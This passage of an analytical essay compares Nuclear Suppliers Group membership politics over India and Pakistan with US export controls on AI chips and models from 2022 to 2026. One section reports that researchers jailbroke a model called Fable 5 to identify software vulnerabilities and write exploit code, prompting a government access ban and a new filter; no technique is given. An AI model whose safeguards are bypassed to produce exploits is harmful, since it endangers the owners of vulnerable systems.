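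The members met in Vienna on 11 November 2016 to discuss a formula for admitting states outside the NPT. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016), described the meeting as the first formal discussion of the subject since the Group began in 1975. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016) quotes China's demand that any formula be "non-discriminatory and applicable to all non-NPT states". Diplomats told the association that members had begun seriously discussing the options but were not yet close to consensus.

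On 6 December Grossi, who was no longer chair but was leading the consultations, circulated a two-page draft and asked for comments within six days. The draft was an exchange of notes in which an applicant outside the NPT would confirm nine commitments. The Arms Control Association obtained a copy. The table compares each commitment with what India had already done.

| Commitment in the draft | India's position in December 2016 |
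|---|---|
| Separate present and future civil facilities from the rest | Already done under its 2006 plan |
| Maintain a declaration of all civil facilities with the IAEA | Already filed |
| Have a safeguards agreement covering declared civil facilities, and future ones that the applicant and the IAEA find eligible | In force |
| Have an additional protocol for the civil facilities | In force since 2014 |
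| Use no supplied item, or anything derived from it, outside safeguards | Already a condition of its purchases |
| Conduct no nuclear test | Only a voluntary moratorium |
| Describe its plans and policies in support of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Not a signatory, but a description would be enough |
| Work towards eliminating nuclear weapons and strengthen the non-proliferation system | Already its declared policy |
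| Join the consensus of all other members on any other applicant outside the NPT | New |

The Arms Control Association complained that the draft asked nothing of India beyond its 2008 promises. This is true of most of the list, but the draft also asked India to promise the Group that it would not test nuclear weapons, which goes further than India's unilateral moratorium. The Wire, an Indian news site, thought this clause alone made New Delhi unlikely to favour the proposal.

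The penalty for testing was vague, however. If a member tested, the others would consult, which could lead to a suspension of transfers and possibly the end of its membership. The association wanted a test to lead automatically to expulsion and an end to trade. In the terms used by Koremenos and colleagues, the members could learn little about India from most of the nine commitments, since it had already met them. They could have learned more from the ban on testing, but much less than if the penalty had been certain.

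Pakistan had a different complaint. The Arms Control Association's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017) reports that a Pakistani spokesman said on 28 December that his government had not received the draft, but that, if reports were accurate, the draft built on India's exemption and was "clearly discriminatory". Pakistan had no additional protocol and no equivalent of India's separation plan, so it would have had to do much more to qualify. Even after joining, it would have needed its own exemption to buy from members that followed the full-scope safeguards rule.

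The members discussed the draft informally that month and did not adopt it. According to Hibbs, one government objected to Grossi's procedure, and others suspected that the proposal favoured India. Grossi, who has since become head of the IAEA, said "We got very close" in an interview that Firstpost's *IAEA chief lauds India's cancer care, wants country in NSG* reported in 2025. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the proposal had failed because several important members opposed it on principle. Neither source is neutral, since the Association had campaigned against the proposal and Grossi had worked closely with American officials on the draft.

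### India's record and Pakistan's

India's case for membership rests on the size of its nuclear programme and its conduct as an exporter. Grossi argued in 2025 that the Group should invite countries with large nuclear programmes and a commitment to responsible trade. A supplier outside the Group can weaken its rules, as the founders feared France would. But India has already promised to follow the guidelines, so the members get much of the benefit of its cooperation without giving it a vote.

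India's conduct as a buyer is less reassuring than its conduct as an exporter. Hibbs recalls that India and Pakistan both spent decades trying to defeat the Group's controls, and he thinks many members would have to revise the risk assessments they formed in those years. India's supporters can answer that India was never bound by those controls and did not pass on what it obtained.

Pakistan's non-proliferation record is weaker than India's. A. Q. Khan, who had brought centrifuge designs home from Europe in the 1970s, later built a business selling the technology. Iran began buying designs and components in the late 1980s. North Korea obtained centrifuges and drawings. Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant, and Khan's network also gave it drawings for a bomb, apparently of Chinese origin. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge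 parts from Malaysia to Libya, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without government authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but did not let foreign investigators question him, so outsiders still disagree about how much the army and successive governments knew.

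Pakistan passed a stricter export control law in 2004 and published control lists the following year. South Asian Voices' *Nuclear Suppliers Group and Its Selective Membership Criteria* argues that these controls take account of the Group's guidelines and that Pakistan would qualify under general criteria. The article also cites American praise for Pakistan's efforts to align its controls with those guidelines. Pakistan's defenders can add that the A. Q. Khan network drew on people and companies in more than thirty countries, including Group members such as Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa.

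The Khan affair is more than twenty years old, and one can reasonably ask how long it should count against Pakistan, but the members also have more recent doubts. In March 2018 the United States sanctioned seven Pakistani companies over nuclear trade. Hibbs reports concern about Pakistan's continuing purchases from China and notes that Pakistan has no significant record of administering nuclear trade controls. Some supplier states told him that Pakistan was not ready.

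Pakistan says it wants the Group to be "a rule-based organization" rather than one driven by commercial and political interests. But equal criteria would not necessarily produce equal results. If members required every applicant to show twenty-five years without serious leaks of nuclear technology, Pakistan would still fail in 2026. Members that favour India could therefore accept China's demand for general criteria and try to include export conduct among them. But China would have to agree to the wording, and it has little reason to accept a test that its partner Pakistan would fail.

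### China's principle and its interest

In June 2016 Wang warned that the non-proliferation system would collapse if governments repeatedly made exceptions to the NPT. He argued that suppliers needed the treaty as a basis for dealing with Iran and North Korea. He answered India's climate argument by offering Chinese cooperation and pointing out that India already cooperated with many members.

China's insistence on NPT membership does not fit well with its call for a formula. If membership were mandatory, India and Pakistan could never qualify, and the NSG's members would have nothing to negotiate. By November China was asking for criteria that states outside the treaty could meet, provided they applied to all such states. Wang had allowed for this in June by calling for "innovative" ways to reach consensus, but the change makes China's position hard to explain by loyalty to the NPT alone.

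Concern for Pakistan better explains China's position. General criteria would either admit Pakistan, which buys Chinese reactors and helps China to balance India, or exclude both countries, and China could accept either result. China also weakened its appeal to principle by continuing to sign reactor contracts with Pakistan after it joined the Group. In a Carnegie Endowment article of June 2016, an Indian commentator found China's talk of nuclear principles laughable, but was hopeful because China had changed its principles before when its interests changed.

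The bargaining fits Davis's account of supplier groups as clubs. One powerful member sponsored a partner, and a rival then demanded the same favour for its own partner. But China's argument also has merit, whatever its motive, because a rule that members apply to everyone is easier to defend to other NPT parties than a second decision for India alone.

### What the smaller states wanted

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were not sponsoring either applicant. They had accepted the waiver reluctantly in 2008, and their objection to it applied more strongly to membership. The waiver let India buy the same nuclear goods as states that had given up nuclear weapons. Membership would also give India a say over what those states could buy, including the many NPT members outside the Group.

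Several governments suggested in autumn 2016 that an applicant should sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. This condition would have tested India's intentions better than Grossi's request for a description of its policy. Every member of the Group had signed the treaty, so they would have been asking for something they had done themselves. In September the Security Council had also called on the remaining states to sign and ratify it.

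India and Pakistan could still have withdrawn from the treaty after signing it. It allows a party to leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a test by one country would give the other an obvious reason to do so. The treaty has also not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An Indian government could fairly ask why its signature should count for more than theirs, although the demand to sign came mainly from states without nuclear weapons.

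### The fear of a permanent Indian veto

The Group decides by consensus, a rule that dates from the assurances given to France in 1975. If India joined first, Pakistan would need its agreement to join, and no Indian government has an obvious reason to give it. India would likewise need Pakistan's agreement if Pakistan joined first, but few members favour that order, so Pakistan is at greater risk of being blocked.

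The members could avoid the problem by admitting both on the same day. They admitted China and three other applicants together in 2004, which is a partial precedent. But India and Pakistan could then each veto any decision of the Group, including controls that they thought helped the other. Members that trust India and distrust Pakistan would also have to accept both or neither.

Grossi's last commitment was meant as an alternative. India would promise to join a consensus of all the other members on Pakistan's application. If India became the 49th member on those terms and the 48 others agreed to admit Pakistan, India would have to agree too. The promise would not apply if even one of them, such as the United States, did not agree, and India could quietly encourage a friendly government to withhold its agreement. The Group has no founding treaty and no court, so the other members could do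 little if India broke its promise.

The clause also covered only applications to join. Pakistan would still need an exemption to buy, which India, as a member, could block. Hibbs objects more generally that taking away one member's vote on another's admission would compromise the consensus principle in a decision of great importance.

### India's entry into three similar bodies

India has joined the three other export control bodies that Obama named in 2010. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime on 27 June 2016, three days after the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Seoul plenary ended, and the regime welcomed India at its Busan plenary that October (Missile Technology Control Regime, 2016). India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, in December 2017, and the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, in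 January 2018. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, India was the only new member that any of the four bodies admitted in 2016.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group all decide by consensus, and China belongs to none of them. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand belong to all three and let India in. This is some evidence, though not proof, that only China keeps India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

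The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the three bodies deal with missiles, arms, and chemical and biological materials, so admitting India to them does less to devalue the NPT. India is also a party to the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons, so it met the treaty obligations that matter most to the Australia Group. Second, Pakistan was not competing for a place in any of the three, so members did not have to worry about which of the two enemies entered first. The three bodies therefore differ from the NSG in China's absence, the smaller role of the NPT and the lack of a rival applicant, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

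Wassenaar comes closest to a fair test, because its list of factors for new members also mentions adherence to the NPT. The three smaller states were willing to admit India there even though it had not joined the treaty. They might do the same in the Nuclear Suppliers Group if China dropped its objection and the United States pressed them, or they might regard nuclear exports as the one field where they cannot make that exception. China's opposition is enough to keep India out, and as long as it continues the three states do not have to decide, so it remains uncertain whether India would otherwise get in.

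Italy's conduct in the missile regime shows that countries other than China can veto an application, and for reasons unrelated to non-proliferation. India had hoped to join in October 2015, but Italy reportedly blocked it because of a dispute over two Italian marines. India accused the marines, who were guarding an oil tanker, of killing two fishermen off its coast in 2012. One of the marines remained in India until the end of May 2016, when India let him go home. Italy did not object when the members considered India's application again in June.

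India could meet Italy's concern without changing its nuclear policy or letting in a rival. China appears to want a route to membership for Pakistan in return for admitting India, which India is unwilling to accept. India did gain leverage, because China applied to the missile regime in 2004 without success and would now need India's consent to enter. But the two countries have not traded one seat for the other.

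India expected its conduct in these bodies to strengthen its nuclear application, but it may have had the opposite effect. "India has been difficult," an official from one member government told Hibbs. The official gave no details because all four bodies keep their proceedings confidential. The evidence is thin, since this is one anonymous judgement that outsiders cannot check. But Hibbs also reports wider concern among working-level officials about whether India shares the Group's aims, and these officials can see how India uses its vote in the bodies it has joined before they decide whether to give it one in the Group.

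### The plenaries since 2017 and the position in 2026

The public statements from later plenaries record less and less progress. At Bern, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2017) noted "the requests for participation that had been submitted", decided to continue discussing states outside the NPT and planned an informal meeting for November. At Jūrmala in Latvia in 2018, the group noted only that discussions of the requests and of states outside the NPT "were continuing". A year later in Kazakhstan, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2019) again said that discussions of the requests "were continuing", but on states outside the NPT it only "noted the discussions", without saying that they would continue.

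The pandemic prevented a plenary in 2020. *Player or pawn?* (Batool, 2023) reports that the meetings of 2022 and 2023 ended without a decision on either country. The chair's account of the 2023 plenary mentions an exchange of information on the 2008 statement about India, which the waiver already requires (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *Chair's Corner*). The next plenary took place in Rio de Janeiro on 10 and 11 July 2024 (Argentina's Foreign Ministry, *Argentina participated in NSG Plenary Meeting*, 2024). In November 2024, Hibbs wrote that the official statements tersely described the applications as under consideration.

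The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, mentions neither the applications nor states outside the NPT. The plenary, held in Cape Town in July 2025, marked the Group's fiftieth anniversary. The omission of India may mean little, because the four short paragraphs also leave out North Korea and Iran, which earlier statements discussed at length. The statement was in the chair's name, whereas those of 2016 to 2019 were on behalf of the plenary. The chair may have issued a short statement because the members could not agree on a longer one.

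Argentina took the chair for 2026. That spring the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told the NPT review conference that it had updated INFCIRC/539 to reflect recent activities. The group's *Chair's Corner* for the Argentine term contained only the words "More information soon". Neither India nor Pakistan had become a member by October.

The delay now also affects Jordan and Namibia, which have applied for membership and are parties to the NPT. Hibbs found that the Group had made no membership decision of any kind since 2018. The last country it admitted was Serbia, in 2013. Some members may be reluctant to give another country a veto in a group of 48, or to admit other applicants while India waits.

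India has continued to collect declarations of support. During Modi's visit to Slovakia in mid-2026, the two governments issued a joint statement in which Slovakia "reaffirmed its constructive approach to India's membership". India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* describes this as support for India's aspirations, but the wording does not promise Slovakia's consent. New Zealand's prime minister used similar language in October 2016, when his country was among those with doubts about admitting India. Australia also restated its support in mid-2026, around the time it settled its terms for selling India uranium.

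Suppose each of the 48 governments has an independent 97% chance of consenting to India's entry. The chance that all of them consent is 0.97^48, or about 23%. If Slovakia and Australia become certain to agree, it rises to about 25%, and if ten governments do, to 31%. If one government is certain to refuse, it is zero. Real governments do not decide independently, and in 2008 each one that gave way made it harder for the rest to hold out. Declarations of support can therefore help isolate an objector, but China has withstood such pressure since 2016.

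India also has less support for membership than governments' public statements suggest. Hibbs reports that a number of significant suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region do not want to admit India or Pakistan now, although some of them officially support India's participation in principle. Such a government can please India by endorsing its membership during a state visit without expecting to have to act on it, because it expects China to block a decision. Relations between China and India had begun to improve by late 2024, and Indian commentators hoped for a compromise over membership, but Hibbs thought the two countries' security disputes were far more pressing than the membership question.

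## How the United States has granted access to AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The nearest thing to a compute regime is American export control, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau can change its rules without any foreign government's consent, whereas the Bush administration needed 44 other governments to agree to the India waiver. Since 2022 the Bureau has published several rules that changed which of the world's buyers have easier access to chips. In 2026 the Commerce Department cut off an AI model's users by sending a letter.

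### Why chips are the controlled item

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Code, research papers and a finished model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) cross borders easily, but chips are expensive physical objects that an exporter can count, and very few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

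Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with nuclear trade. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia. In 1975 the other nuclear suppliers had to win France over because it could have undercut them. Today only China could undercut the United States in AI chips, and its chipmakers have lagged behind Nvidia and TSMC in both quality and volume.

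### From one target to a ranking of states

The first controls, released on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send China the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A year later the Bureau tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly because Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that escaped the first version. It also extended the licence requirement to other countries from which chips might reach China. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the requirement came to cover about 40 countries, as well as Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. The list of countries included the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia but not India.

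In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced this list with a ranking of every country, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Harithas (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described this as a change from a simple line around China and a handful of other countries to a "sweeping, interventionist framework". The table lists the framework's limits, as given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Bureau's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).

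| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 named allies and partners | None | Location in one of the 18 |
| Small orders elsewhere, except in arms-embargoed countries | About 1,700 | None beyond the size of the order |
| Company from the United States or a close ally with "universal" approval | 7% of its chips in any one other country | Security standards, and 75% of its chips kept in the United States and allied countries |
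| Company from any other country that is not under an arms embargo, with "national" approval | About 320,000 over two years | The same security standards |
| Other buyers in the middle group of countries | About 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement | A licence, normally granted until the country reached its limit |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China | Licences normally refused | None available |

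American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. An American cloud company with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 there and another 250,000 either there or in allied countries. It could have placed the remaining 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have had to spread them over at least four countries.

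The framework's most demanding test was for companies. To get approval, a company had to meet standards for ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and personnel, according to the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This was a reasonable screen in the terms used by Koremenos and colleagues. Such checks cost an honest operator money, but they are much harder on one that plans to pass chips to China, because they would expose it.

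Countries faced a looser test. The White House said that the 18 had strong technology protection and "technology ecosystems aligned with" American security and foreign policy interests. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A government outside the group could double its limit by aligning its export controls with those of the United States, but the White House described no way for it to join the 18.

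Being a US ally did not guarantee a place in the top group. Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states are in NATO but were in the middle group, along with Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states and India. Ireland was in the top group although it belongs to no military alliance. The top 18 look more like a list of rich countries with established technology industries and long cooperation on export controls than a list of allies, but the administration published no scores, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed these factors.

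India's place is the hardest to explain by alignment. In 2018 the United States moved India into Country Group A:5, its list of the most favoured destinations for sensitive exports, citing India's status as a Major Defense Partner and its membership of three of the four main export control bodies. Seven years later it limited chip exports to India. Diversion may have been a concern, since Bloomberg had reported in October 2024 that an Indian company was shipping servers with restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. India could still have obtained far more than 50,000 chips if its companies had won approval or American cloud companies had built data centres there.

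*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026), a study by two British academics of access to AI, records strong criticism from allies in the middle group. Poland objected, and the European Commission complained that the rule divided the single market, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18. Nvidia also campaigned against the rule, which would have limited its sales in most of the world.

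### The withdrawal of May 2025

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau promised to formally rescind the framework and issue a replacement. The Bureau did neither for eighteen months.

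The administration's stated reason was that the framework had "stifled American innovation", as quoted in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. This commercial reason matched Nvidia's complaint. The timing also suited diplomacy, because President Trump was in Riyadh that day, starting a Gulf tour on which chips were among the main things he had to offer.

### The Gulf agreements

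The UAE wanted to become a centre for AI, and it had cheap energy and plenty of money to invest. Its leading AI company, G42, had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 promised to remove that equipment.

During Trump's visit, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

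The figure of 500,000 is ten times the abandoned framework's limit for a middle-group country, but this comparison overstates the change. G42's share would have been 200,000 chips over two years, and the framework would have allowed about 320,000 to a company that met its security standards. American companies could have placed hundreds of thousands more in the UAE under the 7% limit. The larger change was that the UAE negotiated its own conditions, including investment in the United States, whereas the framework had published its conditions for every company.

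Members of Congress from both parties objected that the chips or their computing power could reach China, particularly since no rule had replaced the framework. There was also a question of private interest, because an Emirati investment company, MGX, had chosen a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment. The New York Times investigated the two transactions in September 2025 and found no evidence that either was explicitly offered in return for the other. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

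Actual approvals came slowly and were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-owned company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The day before, the Saudi crown prince had visited the White House, where he raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion and Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally. Because the investment pledge and the ally designation came in the same week, the timing cannot show which mattered more.

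The UAE's position improved again in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed it from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5. D:3 lists countries of concern over chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 lists those of concern over missiles. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the Bureau cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American security interests and its commitments to protect American technology.

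India was also a Major Defense Partner when it entered the same group, but it belonged to three of the four export control bodies, while the UAE belongs to none. This is fairly strong evidence that the Bureau prioritised alignment, because it named the defence relationship as a ground and did not insist on membership of these bodies, the usual sign of good export practice.

The upgrade allows licence-free sales of advanced chips only to a list of named parties, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Conventus Law advises exporters to check that the final recipient and every end user are approved, and notes that other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The United States thus gave the UAE favoured status for most goods but trusted only selected companies with AI chips. The companies' security practices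 probably influenced the selection, though the Bureau has not published its assessment of each company.

### Pax Silica and India's late entry

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals to finished chips. Its first signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026. The Quint's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Alliance* also lists Greece as a member.

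India was absent from the launch of Pax Silica, when its relations with Washington were poor. The United States had imposed a 50% tariff on Indian goods, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. India joined on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) connects its entry with the easing of those disputes, and *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) calls it another sign that the two countries were "resetting ties after a turbulent year".

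India's relations with Washington changed in those ten weeks, but its chip industry and export controls hardly did. This is good evidence that alignment, or at least a political truce, determined when India joined. It fits Davis's account of clubs that keep their entry rules vague so that members can admit their friends. But India also offered many of the world's chip designers and a large market, and without these the truce might not have led to an invitation.

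India signed the coalition's declaration and a separate joint statement with the United States on an "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership", according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*. Unlike the India waiver, these documents did not lift a ban, because no country-wide licence requirement or limit had applied to chips for India since the framework's withdrawal. Membership also did not guarantee India any chips.

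The coalition gave its other members little protection. In November 2026 the Bureau began requiring a licence for chips bound for Singapore and made it harder for Israeli chip designers to have their chips manufactured.

### The licence requirement on Anthropic's models

Until June 2026, US export controls covered only AI hardware and, briefly on paper, the weights of the most advanced models. The United States then applied them to the use of a running model, which legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski regarded as a first.

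The American AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of organisations defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either one, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

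The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The government's letter gave no details of the threat, so outsiders have little to compare Anthropic's account with.

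The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A user receives a model's answers but not its weights or code, so it is hard to say that the company has exported the technology. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

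The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted what he called "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption covered a list of named entities, as well as the foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

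Anthropic made concessions to get this result. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government early access to powerful new models, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a common industry standard.

The stated reason for the restrictions was security, and the new filter directly addressed the reported weakness. The dispute also had a political background, though the evidence for a political motive is circumstantial. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He also cites a Politico report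 that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers that same month at the government's request, which is evidence against the idea that the administration was simply punishing one company.

Alignment with the United States did not protect other countries from losing access. A hospital in Britain lost it at the same moment as a company in India, and the first users to get it back were American. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A country that has imported chips can keep running them if relations worsen, as India kept running the reactor that Canada had supplied, but it can lose access to a model on someone else's servers the same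 day.

### Sales to China

Since January 2026, Chinese buyers have had a real prospect of getting some powerful chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the Bureau's presumption that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the best chips, and for equivalent or weaker chips. The Bureau now considers each application on its merits.

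The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply and that the sale will not divert manufacturing capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Chinese recipients must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Commercial interest appears to have decided this case. Trump had announced the previous month that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds, and the conditions protect American buyers at least as carefully as they limit Chinese military use. Supporters also argued, on strategic grounds, that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia will be slower to adopt Huawei's chips. China, the original target of the controls, could not obtain the newest chips, but it could obtain others in quantities that the 2025 framework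 would have denied to most buyers in India.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under export controls. On 16 November the Bureau used its existing powers to issue an interim rule on such access, which took effect three days later and was still open for comment in December.

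The rule avoids the legal problem of the Anthropic letter by controlling the chips rather than the online service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the 50,000 chips that the old framework allowed a middle-group country.

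The rule covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, it needs authorisation for those chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were serving such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, has generally exempted existing contracts.

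One exemption allows data centres to serve Chinese companies without a licence if the chips only run systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media.

The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were already seeking records about the government's handling of a diversion case in Singapore. Singapore and Thailand are long-standing security partners of the United States, so the decision fits an explanation based on security practice better than one based on alignment. The evidence is only moderate, because the Bureau's finding about risk is general and the affected governments have had no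 public hearing.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in all five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The difference has a security reason, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

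Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds two cases in which access does not follow strategic alignment. Chips for the UAE still need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on the approved list. Israeli chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status open to those from Taiwan and the most favoured countries, so some could face immediate disruption at the factories that make their chips.

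Finally, the rule removed the 2025 framework from the regulations, including its controls on model weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn had correctly predicted, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), that the concerns behind the framework would continue to motivate Trump's officials. Both administrations wanted to keep Chinese companies from using American chips through third countries. The new rule has no worldwide quantity limits, but it has a list of suspect countries that the Bureau can extend.

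### Who decides, and who can take access away

The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. The favoured states had no vote on it. Under the India waiver, one friendly supplier can keep nuclear trade with India open, but a state that depends on American chips has no such protection because the United States can withdraw access on its own.

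The table gives the position in December 2026.

| State | Treatment | Stated ground | Conditions accepted | Who decided | How access could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Britain and other close allies | No country-wide licence requirement | Strong technology protection and shared interests | Checks on data-centre customers linked to China | The Bureau | The Bureau adds the country to its licence list |
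| India | No country-wide licence requirement; member of Pax Silica | Major Defense Partner; member of three export control bodies | The same customer checks; the Pax Silica declaration, which is separate from chip licensing | The Bureau for chips, the State Department for Pax Silica | The Bureau adds India to its licence list |
| UAE | Named companies may buy without a licence; others need one | Major Defense Partner; promises to protect technology | Approval of each company; safeguards against diversion; investment in American data centres | The president and the Commerce Department | The Bureau removes a company from the approved list or changes the country's status |
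| Saudi Arabia | Individual approval for Humain, up to 35,000 chips | Strategic partnership on AI | Security and reporting requirements; large promised investments alongside | The president and the Commerce Department | The department revokes or declines to renew its approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required, except for American-headquartered companies | Risk of diversion to China | Monthly reports by exporters using the exemption | The Treasury and the National Security Council, through the Bureau | The Bureau refuses licences or narrows the exemption |
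| China | Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips; newer chips normally refused | Sales that leave American supply and security intact | Limit of half the American volume; customer screening | The president, through the Bureau | The Bureau refuses licences or restores the presumption of refusal |

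## Proposals for an AI compute regime and what the nuclear cases teach them

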